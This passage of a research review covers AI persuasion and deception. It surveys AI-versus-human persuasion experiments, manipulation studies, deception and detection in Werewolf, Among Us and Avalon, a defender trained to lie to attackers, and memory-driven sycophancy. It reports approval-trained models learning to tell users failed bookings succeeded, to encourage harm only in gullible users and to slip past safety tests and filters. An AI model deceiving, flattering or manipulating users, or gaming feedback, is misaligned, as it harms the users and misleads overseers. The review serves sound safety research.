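Only DeepSeek-V3.1 made noticeably better predictions when given a profile of the person's background. The models were mediocre at judging how much a conversation had changed someone's beliefs. Even the best correlation, 0.460, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in belief change.

This tests prediction after the fact, and a persuader might still use a profile to choose a better opening. The transcript may also contain what the profile would reveal, because people explain their circumstances when they ask for advice. Still, an agent that has to choose its words by predicting their effect on a person would be using a rough model of that person. These four AI models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may predict better.

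### AI against expert persuaders

*This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates in which Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, did about as well as 20 experienced debaters, winning 51.2% of the time according to people who rated the debates. Expert human persuaders might be expected to do better because they can read the person they are talking to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how much the conversations changed people's opinions. In the first, British participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated.

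The human persuaders included random online workers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it:

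| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All four leads are highly significant. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, had no scaffold for modeling the other person. They were prompted to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

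None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts, and the AI systems outperformed them by 6.0 points. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing whether attention to the individual makes people more persuasive. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when facts weren't working.

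### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the AI's lead by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

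Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that much of the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. If so, a persuader does not need a detailed model of the reader, because there is a good chance that at least one of 37 claims will suit them. The researchers mention such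 a match as one of several possible explanations. Another is that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five afterward. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen claims that suited the listener, or seemed more human or more sincere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so modeling the listener might still help when a persuader can make only a limited number of claims.

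False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). A deceiver may therefore not need to know which falsehood someone will accept, at least on policy questions that the person can't check during the conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which again requires no model of the individual donor.

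Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, at 0.4 points, was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

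### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The experiments with expert persuaders don't separate manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. There were three conditions:

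- With explicit steering, Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it.
- With non-explicit steering, it had a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues, and its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, participants turned over cards with information selected to favor one side.

Conversations with the model lasted at least five turns. Participants could then act on their opinion, first by committing in principle and then with money. This matters because people can report an opinion on a slider without intending to act on it.

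The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative cues (propensity) and how much participants' beliefs and behavior changed compared with the control group (efficacy). Only the results from non-explicit steering show how readily the model manipulates without being told to.

Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues when instructed to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behavior. But more frequent cues did not reliably mean more success, and the results differed significantly across topics and countries.

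Several things could explain this. Some cues may put people off. A model with a covert goal can also persuade with ordinary arguments, and the efficacy measure includes any change of mind, even one that came from a sound argument. The model might also use more manipulative cues when a participant resists, which would hide a real effect.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues in which a model given only a covert harmful goal shifted people's decisions nearly as much as one also given explicit psychological strategies. Shen and colleagues also scored their own 1,035 conversations using four existing methods for judging manipulation or persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with how much participants' beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak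 (0.137). However, they counted changes in either direction, so their measure doesn't distinguish participants who followed the model's advice from those who moved away from it.

None of these studies required the model to write down what the participant believed, but they show that the number of manipulative tactics in a conversation is a poor measure of how much the conversation influences a person. Evaluating a modeling scaffold only by counting these tactics could therefore miss a real increase in influence or suggest an increase where there was none.

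## Using models of others to detect and resist deception

In the persuasion experiments, the persuader was the one with a model of the other party. Listeners can also model speakers, by asking what the speaker knows, wants them to believe and would gain if they believed it. If scaffolds for this kind of modeling help listeners more than speakers, deception would succeed less often once everyone used them.

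### Which side has the easier task

Modeling others arguably helps the target of deception more than the deceiver. A deceiver has to tell a story that fits what the target already knows, then keep adapting it as the target asks questions. The target only has to recognize once that the speaker is hostile. It can then stop cooperating or warn others, even if it never works out which statements were false. The ℵ-IPOMDP agent does something similar when it detects that its opponent fits none of the types in its model.

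But a deceiver knows the truth, and it can be honest for most of a conversation and lie only once, when it matters most. The target doesn't know whether there is a lie to find, so it has to judge every message and may mistake honest ones for lies. Modeling the deceiver may not end the contest, because the deceiver can respond by reasoning more deeply, as in the arms race Sarkadi simulated.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a detector can miss when its false alarms must be kept rare. It tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on records of AI agents at work. The probe separated falsification from other behavior very well, with an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of falsification cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The probe doesn't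 model anyone's beliefs, but a detector that did would face the same trade-off.

Games can also favor the deceiver's side for reasons that have little to do with lying, so a high win rate for that side is weak evidence that it lies well. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from 2024. In this game, impostors secretly kill crewmates, who complete tasks and vote to eject suspected impostors. The impostors won far more often. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to hiding being easier than getting a majority to agree on the right suspect. The impostors were mostly vague or evasive and seldom told outright lies, and deceiving more often had no reliable link to winning.

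### Do models lie better than they detect lies?

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both deception and its detection directly. Eight language-model agents played Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately labeled it deceptive or honest, and the other players judged its honesty. The abstract reports 7,320 statements from 100 games. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and the other players' judgments were 52% accurate.

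The paper's own tables don't match these figures. They cover 324 statements, which at the reported average of 32.4 per game would be only ten games. Werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, or 76%. The counts of right and wrong judgments imply an accuracy of 57%:

| Speaker's own label | Others judged it deceptive | Others judged it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 702 | 526 |
| Honest | 213 | 270 |

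The players did only slightly better than chance, flagging 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones. Because 72% of the statements were deceptive, a player who flagged every statement would have been right 72% of the time. Flagging statements at random would also have given about the reported precision (the share of flagged statements that were deceptive) of 71–73%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Ordinary villagers have no role to hide, yet they labeled 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. The low accuracy may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as deceptive. Joshi similarly criticizes these self-reports as a weaker standard than facts logged by the game software.

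Players' roles are a better standard, but the results measured against them are mixed. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. In another of the paper's tables, however, the villagers' final suspicion of werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of their own allies, the Seer (54%) and the Doctor (52%).

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared the two skills across 18 models in 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate. Both use the Elo system from chess. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' average rating is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

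E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1500 has a 24% chance of beating a crew rated 1700 (E = 0.24), so it gains about 24 points if it wins and drops about 8 if it loses.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models but about the same detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that, as of April 2025, frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

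Team size may exaggerate this gap, as it may have in Zhang and colleagues' tournaments. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so models that are equally good at both roles would have more extreme deception ratings than detection ratings. The ratings also count wins that involve no deception or detection, since crewmates can win by finishing their tasks and impostors by running out the clock.

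### The accuser or the accusation

Part of a listener's difficulty may be deciding how much to trust a speaker who accuses someone else. Suppose a third of the other players in Werewolf are wolves. A villager's accusations are right half the time, and a wolf's are right 10% of the time. If a listener is 90% sure that the accuser is a villager, the chance that the accused player is a wolf is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%

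If the listener is only 20% sure, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. This is less than one third, so the accusation should make the accused player look more innocent.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested how 40 configurations of open-weight models respond to accusations. They took 1,224 messages from 200 Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another. Each model read the game so far from a village player's viewpoint and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then read the message and reported how far each belief had shifted, again from −3 to +3. The table shows the average shifts when the accuser was in fact on the wolves' side:

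| Trust in the accuser beforehand | Accused, smallest models | Accused, largest models | Accuser, smallest models | Accuser, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.56 | +0.47 |

When a player they distrusted accused someone, the largest models (30 to 120 billion parameters) became more suspicious of the accuser and slightly less suspicious of the accused. The smallest models (up to 4 billion parameters) followed the accusation whoever made it, and even trusted a suspected wolf more after it accused someone.

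When models trusted an accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (+0.94 on average) or a wolf (+0.96). Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to consider that the accuser may be mistaken or lying. That judgment seems too harsh, because a village player can't see anyone's role and has no reason to treat two equally trusted accusers differently. The models' mistake may have been trusting the wolf.

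The experiment didn't test a scaffold, because no prompt told the models to think about the accuser's motives. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored its answer, and they didn't test closed frontier models. They suggest trying a prompt that encourages skepticism.

An agent that writes down a belief may not act on it. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) privately asked agents about their beliefs after every message in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and kept the questions and answers out of the agents' memory. In one game, two Mafia members criticized a player named Gray. Another agent, Bailey, moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects and later voted Gray out, although it still labeled Gray a villager with 75% confidence.

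The agents were also overconfident. In 30 games with a DeepSeek model, the non-Mafia agents gave 722 role guesses at least 80% confidence. They averaged 89.6% confidence in these guesses, but only 61.4% were right. Agents also often mistakenly predicted that another player suspected them. In 5,301 comparisons, they predicted this 1,105 times, but the other players' answers showed such suspicion only 420 times.

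### Training a detector to ask what a speaker wants

To train models to detect deception with the help of theory of mind, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, built a collection of the same name with 5,000 statements from 250 simulated Avalon games. They removed Merlin and the other special roles, which left three good players and two evil ones, and made one good player the Investigator. After each round, the Investigator takes these steps:

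1. It writes two explanations of each other player's behavior, one assuming that the player is good and one assuming that the player is evil.
2. It rates its suspicion of each player on a five-level scale.
3. It states what each player believes.
4. For players it strongly suspects, it also states what they want others to believe, and why.
5. It makes a public statement and names the players it thinks are evil.

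In one example, an evil player deflects an accusation after a failed quest. The Investigator infers that this player expects the ambiguity to delay a firm accusation.

Saad and colleagues took 37 tactics from communication theory and sorted them by how a statement treats the truth and what social goal it serves. The tactics include "truthful misdirection", which uses accurate facts to undermine someone, and "hard lying", which asserts something the speaker knows to be false. One version of the detector also labels the tactics other players use.

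They trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on the other 25 games and on 20 games between people. The table shows how often it named exactly the two evil players at the end, with the better of two reward designs:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Simulated games | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, belief steps | 24% | 40% |
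| Untrained, belief steps and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Trained, belief steps | 64% | 40% |
| Trained, belief steps and tactics | 72% | 35% |

The best version solved 18 of the 25 simulated games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 16. That is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the belief steps help, because the untrained model had to write them too. The gain came from training, and Saad and colleagues' main results don't include a version trained only to name the evil players. With 25 games, the standard error of a difference is about 13 percentage points, so the 8-point benefit from labeling tactics could easily be noise.

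The improvement mostly disappeared in the games between people, where training made the model's final verdicts hardly more accurate. Training did improve its guesses during those games. Its F1 score, which combines the share of evil players it found with the share of its accusations that were right, rose from 0.46 to 0.60 with belief steps alone and from 0.43 to 0.58 with tactics. Language models had written nearly all the dialogue in the training games to fit assigned tactics, and Saad and colleagues deliberately made some of the deceivers clumsy, so the detector may have partly learned how language models portray liars.

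### Moving the inference out of the language model

Finding a liar is partly ordinary logic. Suppose two of five Avalon players are evil. Alice and Bob fail a quest together, and so do Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, is good. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to make this deduction.

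Their agent, GRAIL, leaves such inferences to a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities by rules and probabilities. The graph contains every player's role and the public record of teams, votes and quest results. One rule requires exactly two evil players. The researchers trained a small neural network on the records of more than 100,000 games, without dialogue, to estimate from the public record how likely each player is to be evil. An algorithm then finds the most likely combination of roles.

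The language model contributes only a hint about each player. It judges from the discussion whether the player now seems more suspicious, less suspicious or the same. The program converts that judgment into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, and increases β as the game goes on. GRAIL approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. The language model also receives these beliefs about the players when it writes GRAIL's messages.

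Rahimirad and colleagues played 20 games for each pairing of teams, again without Merlin. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1. The good team's win rates were:

| Good team | Against evil ReCon | Against evil DeepSeek-R1 | Against evil o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Playing for the good side, GRAIL won 41 of these 60 games and ReCon won 18. Both used the same model, so calculating players' roles from the public record clearly worked better than reflecting on them in writing. GRAIL did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 while writing less than a tenth as much text.

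ReCon's evil team was the hardest opponent for all four good teams. DeepSeek-R1 was better than ReCon on the good side but worse on the evil side, so a stronger base model probably doesn't explain ReCon's success as evil. When both sides used ReCon, good won 15% of games, compared with the 19.4% that Wang and colleagues reported. This is evidence against their view that ReCon is more useful for detecting deception than for deceiving. But the experiment didn't include GPT-4.1 without ReCon, so it can't show how much the scaffold added on either side.

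GRAIL also performed well against people. Two people played evil against a team of one person and three agents, in 15 games with GRAIL agents and 15 with o4-mini agents. The GRAIL teams won 67% of their games and the o4-mini teams won 27% (p = 0.054). GRAIL also voted on teams more accurately than the human players did.

The graph helps an agent detect deception but doesn't make it a better speaker. It estimates which players are evil, something the evil players already know, and it doesn't write or revise messages. Rahimirad and colleagues note that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively and tended to repeat itself, although human players rated its suggestions as more helpful than those of the human on its team.

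An evil player could still use the graph by running the same calculation from a good player's viewpoint to see which vote or team would make it look less suspicious. Rahimirad and colleagues plan to add second-order beliefs so that the agent can both detect and produce subtler deception.

### Lying to an attacker

*Playing Along* studies a defender, called a "double agent", that models an attacker in order to deceive it. The attacker wants a private fact, such as which team someone works on, and already knows part of the answer. If the defender refuses to answer, the attacker knows that the system is on guard and may try another method. A careless lie may contradict something the attacker knows. The defender therefore has to work out what the attacker believes and tell a lie that fits those beliefs.

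Even when prompted to reason about the attacker's beliefs, models usually failed to fool it in the harder scenarios, where the attacker had prior knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 34% of the time, GPT-5.4 27%, and Qwen3-14B 13%. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct guesses about the attacker's beliefs raised its success rate to 41%. This training also helped in the runs without strategic hints. The attackers were language models, so people might be harder or easier to fool.

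Rewarding a model for understanding an attacker made it better at lying, even though the reward sounds purely defensive. The model was told to mislead the attacker both before and after training, so the result concerns its capability to deceive, not its propensity. The result also doesn't show that lying protects data better than refusing. In this experiment, even a refusal that reveals nothing counts as a failure, because it doesn't fool the attacker.

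The technique is defensive only if the person asking is an attacker. Every conversation in the experiment is with an attacker, and the researchers treat telling attackers from ordinary users as a separate problem. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about a colleague are attackers, and that a classifier flags 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. It flags 18 attackers and 49 honest users, so if the system lies to everyone flagged, 73% of the people it lies to are honest users. Unlike a refusal, a convincing lie gives these users no reason to ask someone else.

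## Assistants that keep a model of their user

Ordinary assistants model people to help them, unlike the defender in *Playing Along*, which does it to lie to them. An assistant may model the same user for months. It can learn far more about that user than a poker agent learns about an opponent, and the user rarely sees what it has inferred.

An assistant can model its user in three ways. It can write down what it thinks the user believes or wants before it answers, as many of the scaffolds in games do. It can keep a memory or profile, a file of facts and preferences that a program saves from past conversations and adds to later prompts. The language model also forms internal representations of the user, even if nobody asks it to. These are patterns in the model's activations, and researchers can read some of them with probes.

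### How the same inference can help or steer

Suppose a student asks a tutoring assistant why a coin falls faster than a feather. If the assistant first notes that the student "thinks heavier things always fall faster", it can correct that mistake instead of giving a general lecture on gravity. A sales assistant might note that a customer "thinks the discount ends tonight" and leave that mistake uncorrected because it encourages the customer to buy.

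A stored memory saves users from repeating themselves and can reveal patterns that no single message shows. Someone who mentions sleeping badly in five conversations may be in distress. But a salesperson could use the same record to learn when that person is most likely to give in and which appeals have worked before.

Internal representations of the user let a model adapt without an extra step. Street expects models to take a more sympathetic tone with distressed users, but also cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to people who seem less knowledgeable. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that an assistant may infer that a user is paranoid and reinforce their unfounded fears.

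*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, argues that a misaligned model would be better at deceiving users if it could infer facts about them. Wrong inferences are also dangerous when an assistant can act on them. In one of Street's examples, an assistant mistakes a complaint about a boss for a request to send a resignation email.

### Learning to single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' approval could lead it to use information about users against them. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the approved responses more likely.

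The model worked as a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, an adviser on risky decisions and a source of answers to political questions. When every user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. For instance, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

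Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful responses. These "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged a destructive habit, while the others approved of responsible advice. The background text about gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

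A simplified calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of responsible advice. Giving everyone responsible advice earns 98% approval, encouraging everyone earns 2%, and tailoring the answer to the user earns 100%. Tailoring gains only two points over responsible advice for everyone, but it loses no approval from the other users, so training on approval does not discourage it.

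Training had built the model's response to gullible users into its weights, so it never had to write down who was gullible. The background text made these users fairly easy to recognize, although the result also held when the text didn't describe them as gullible. Real users might give weaker clues, and nobody knows how many would reward harmful advice. Harmful behavior also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters on user feedback. All of these models date from 2024.

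### Mitigations that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior. But it improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general prompt, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that passed. The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk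 users out of traveling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognize as manipulation.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model's scores were the same as before training. The test questions don't come from people with the traits that trigger the behavior, so to detect it, a developer would have to test the model with many kinds of users, including rare ones.

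### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory makes it worse, without any special training. For science, medical and moral questions with agreed answers, they simulated an earlier conversation in which the user expressed a mistaken view. The model then answered the question with either the full conversation in its prompt or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

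Sycophancy here is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's wrong answer, among those it gets right without any history. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

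The rates without history are above zero because the model's answers vary between runs. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, totaling 47 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar jump, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The notes often included the user's opinion but left out the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when it had criticized that view. The rate fell, to 6.9%, only when the user had also accepted the criticism.

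The way the notes were presented also affected sycophancy. When Bensal and colleagues presented the full conversation as a set of memories, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% for the same text with a minimal prompt. Calling something a memory may lead a model to give it more weight. The effect can also help the user, since accurate beliefs in memory often moved models from a wrong answer to the right one.

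The moral questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model given only a note about the user's principles might reasonably answer by them, while one given the full conversation also has the arguments against them. That explanation doesn't apply to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added false but familiar memories to such questions, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

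### Real histories and useful memories

These conversations were artificial and contained a mistake on the point the model was asked about. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their normal queries, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a profile distilled from it, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts.

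They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophancy with no history | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
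| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, as in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues. GPT-5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable. But the newer GPT-5.2 was highly susceptible to Mem0's notes, so a model that is little affected by ordinary personal details may still be swayed by a stored opinion about the question at hand. Llama 4 Scout also became more sycophantic (+15) with a history of conversations unrelated to any user, which suggests that long prompts can increase sycophancy without any user model.

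Jain and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain political topics, and the students rated how well the explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could accurately infer a student's politics. Ratings were then about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it couldn't. This is more direct evidence that a better user model can lead to more mirroring.

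*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It tested five models on 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. Without information about the person, the models gave sycophantic answers 7.3% to 20.3% of the time. With a memory of the person's circumstances, they did so 1.3% to 6.7% of the time.

This is probably because their memories contained different information and their judge defined sycophancy differently. The judge called an answer sycophantic if it supported the user's plan without raising critical missing information. A memory that the user has a heart condition helps a model challenge the user's plan to run a marathon, while a memory that the user believes a myth may lead the model to repeat it.

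Memory still caused problems in this experiment. The models made up facts in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, compared with at most 1% without memory, and generally mentioned fewer things they didn't know about the person. Litvak and Liu reduced both problems by organizing the memory under six headings, such as health, deadlines and dependents, and marking gaps as unknown. Made-up facts then appeared in 1.7% to 4.0% of answers, and sycophancy fell to 3.7% or less.

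In one example, a cancer survivor asked for help with a letter refusing vaccines. With memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer but wrote the letter. With the gaps marked, it first asked what his oncologist had said. Marking the gaps made answers less useful by an average of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, because the models asked more questions before helping.

### Letting users see and edit the model

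One possible safeguard is to show users what the assistant has inferred about them. In 2024, researchers built a prototype around Llama 2 Chat 13B, using probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A dashboard beside the chat displayed these estimates and let the user change them. Participants in a small study liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The study didn't test whether the dashboard made anyone harder to manipulate.

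A model may infer much more about its user than four demographic traits. Choi and colleagues later trained decoders to extract a wider range of beliefs about the user from the model's activations. The decoders were more accurate than asking the model directly. The decoders also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers altered its internal state, which suggests that the decoded beliefs affect its behavior.

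Even a perfect display would help only if users recognized a problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily objected to invasions of privacy and apparent commercial motives, but often missed flattery or accepted it as normal politeness. A smaller group preferred some of the manipulative replies because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Users might correct a wrong age on a dashboard but see no reason to delete an accurate note that they respond well to praise.

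### Restricting what an inference can influence

Another approach is to let the assistant keep its notes but restrict how they can affect its answers. Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0. They measured sycophancy on the moral questions, and also ran a separate test of memory to check that the system could still recall facts:

| Version | Sycophancy | Accuracy on the memory test |
|---|---|---|
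| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of the whole conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation worked better than a warning. But even with summaries, sycophancy was about twice the 6.1% measured with the full conversation. When Mem0 drew on the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own opinions. Bensal and colleagues expect summaries to work less well as histories grow and contain contradictions.

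None of these changes specifically limits persuasion. In the closest evidence, a persuader trained by Han and colleagues lost only about a quarter of its effect when they removed its information about the listener. Removing such information may protect people even less, since personalization added little in the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

A designer could also separate the module that models the user from the module that has a goal, such as making a sale, and limit what information passes between them. A tutor could receive the instruction "use a simpler example" without learning that the student is lonely or anxious. Separation alone achieves little, since Han and colleagues' persuader benefited from estimates that a separate network made. None of these experiments tested such a limit as a safeguard. The limit also leaves a gap, because the module that writes the reply usually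 has to read the user's messages and can form its own internal model of the user.

### What a log of inferences can show

Developers can also log the assistant's written inferences for later auditing. Because the notes are in ordinary language, an auditor can fairly easily search a year of them for words such as "lonely" or "in debt", compare each note with what the user said, and see which replies followed it. Reading internal representations requires a trained probe or decoder and access to the model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the reply, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes too.

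A written inference may also have little to do with the reply. Williams and colleagues asked one of their therapy models, trained with 10% gameable users, to reason in private before it answered. The model almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. An auditor who looked only for hostile intentions would have found very few, but the logs would still have been useful because they often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit.

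Accurate notes can also be hard to audit, since harmful ones evidently don't always look different from harmless ones. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when a memory would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Most did only modestly better than guessing (an AUROC below 0.70), even when they had both the question and the notes. A more capable auditor might do better.

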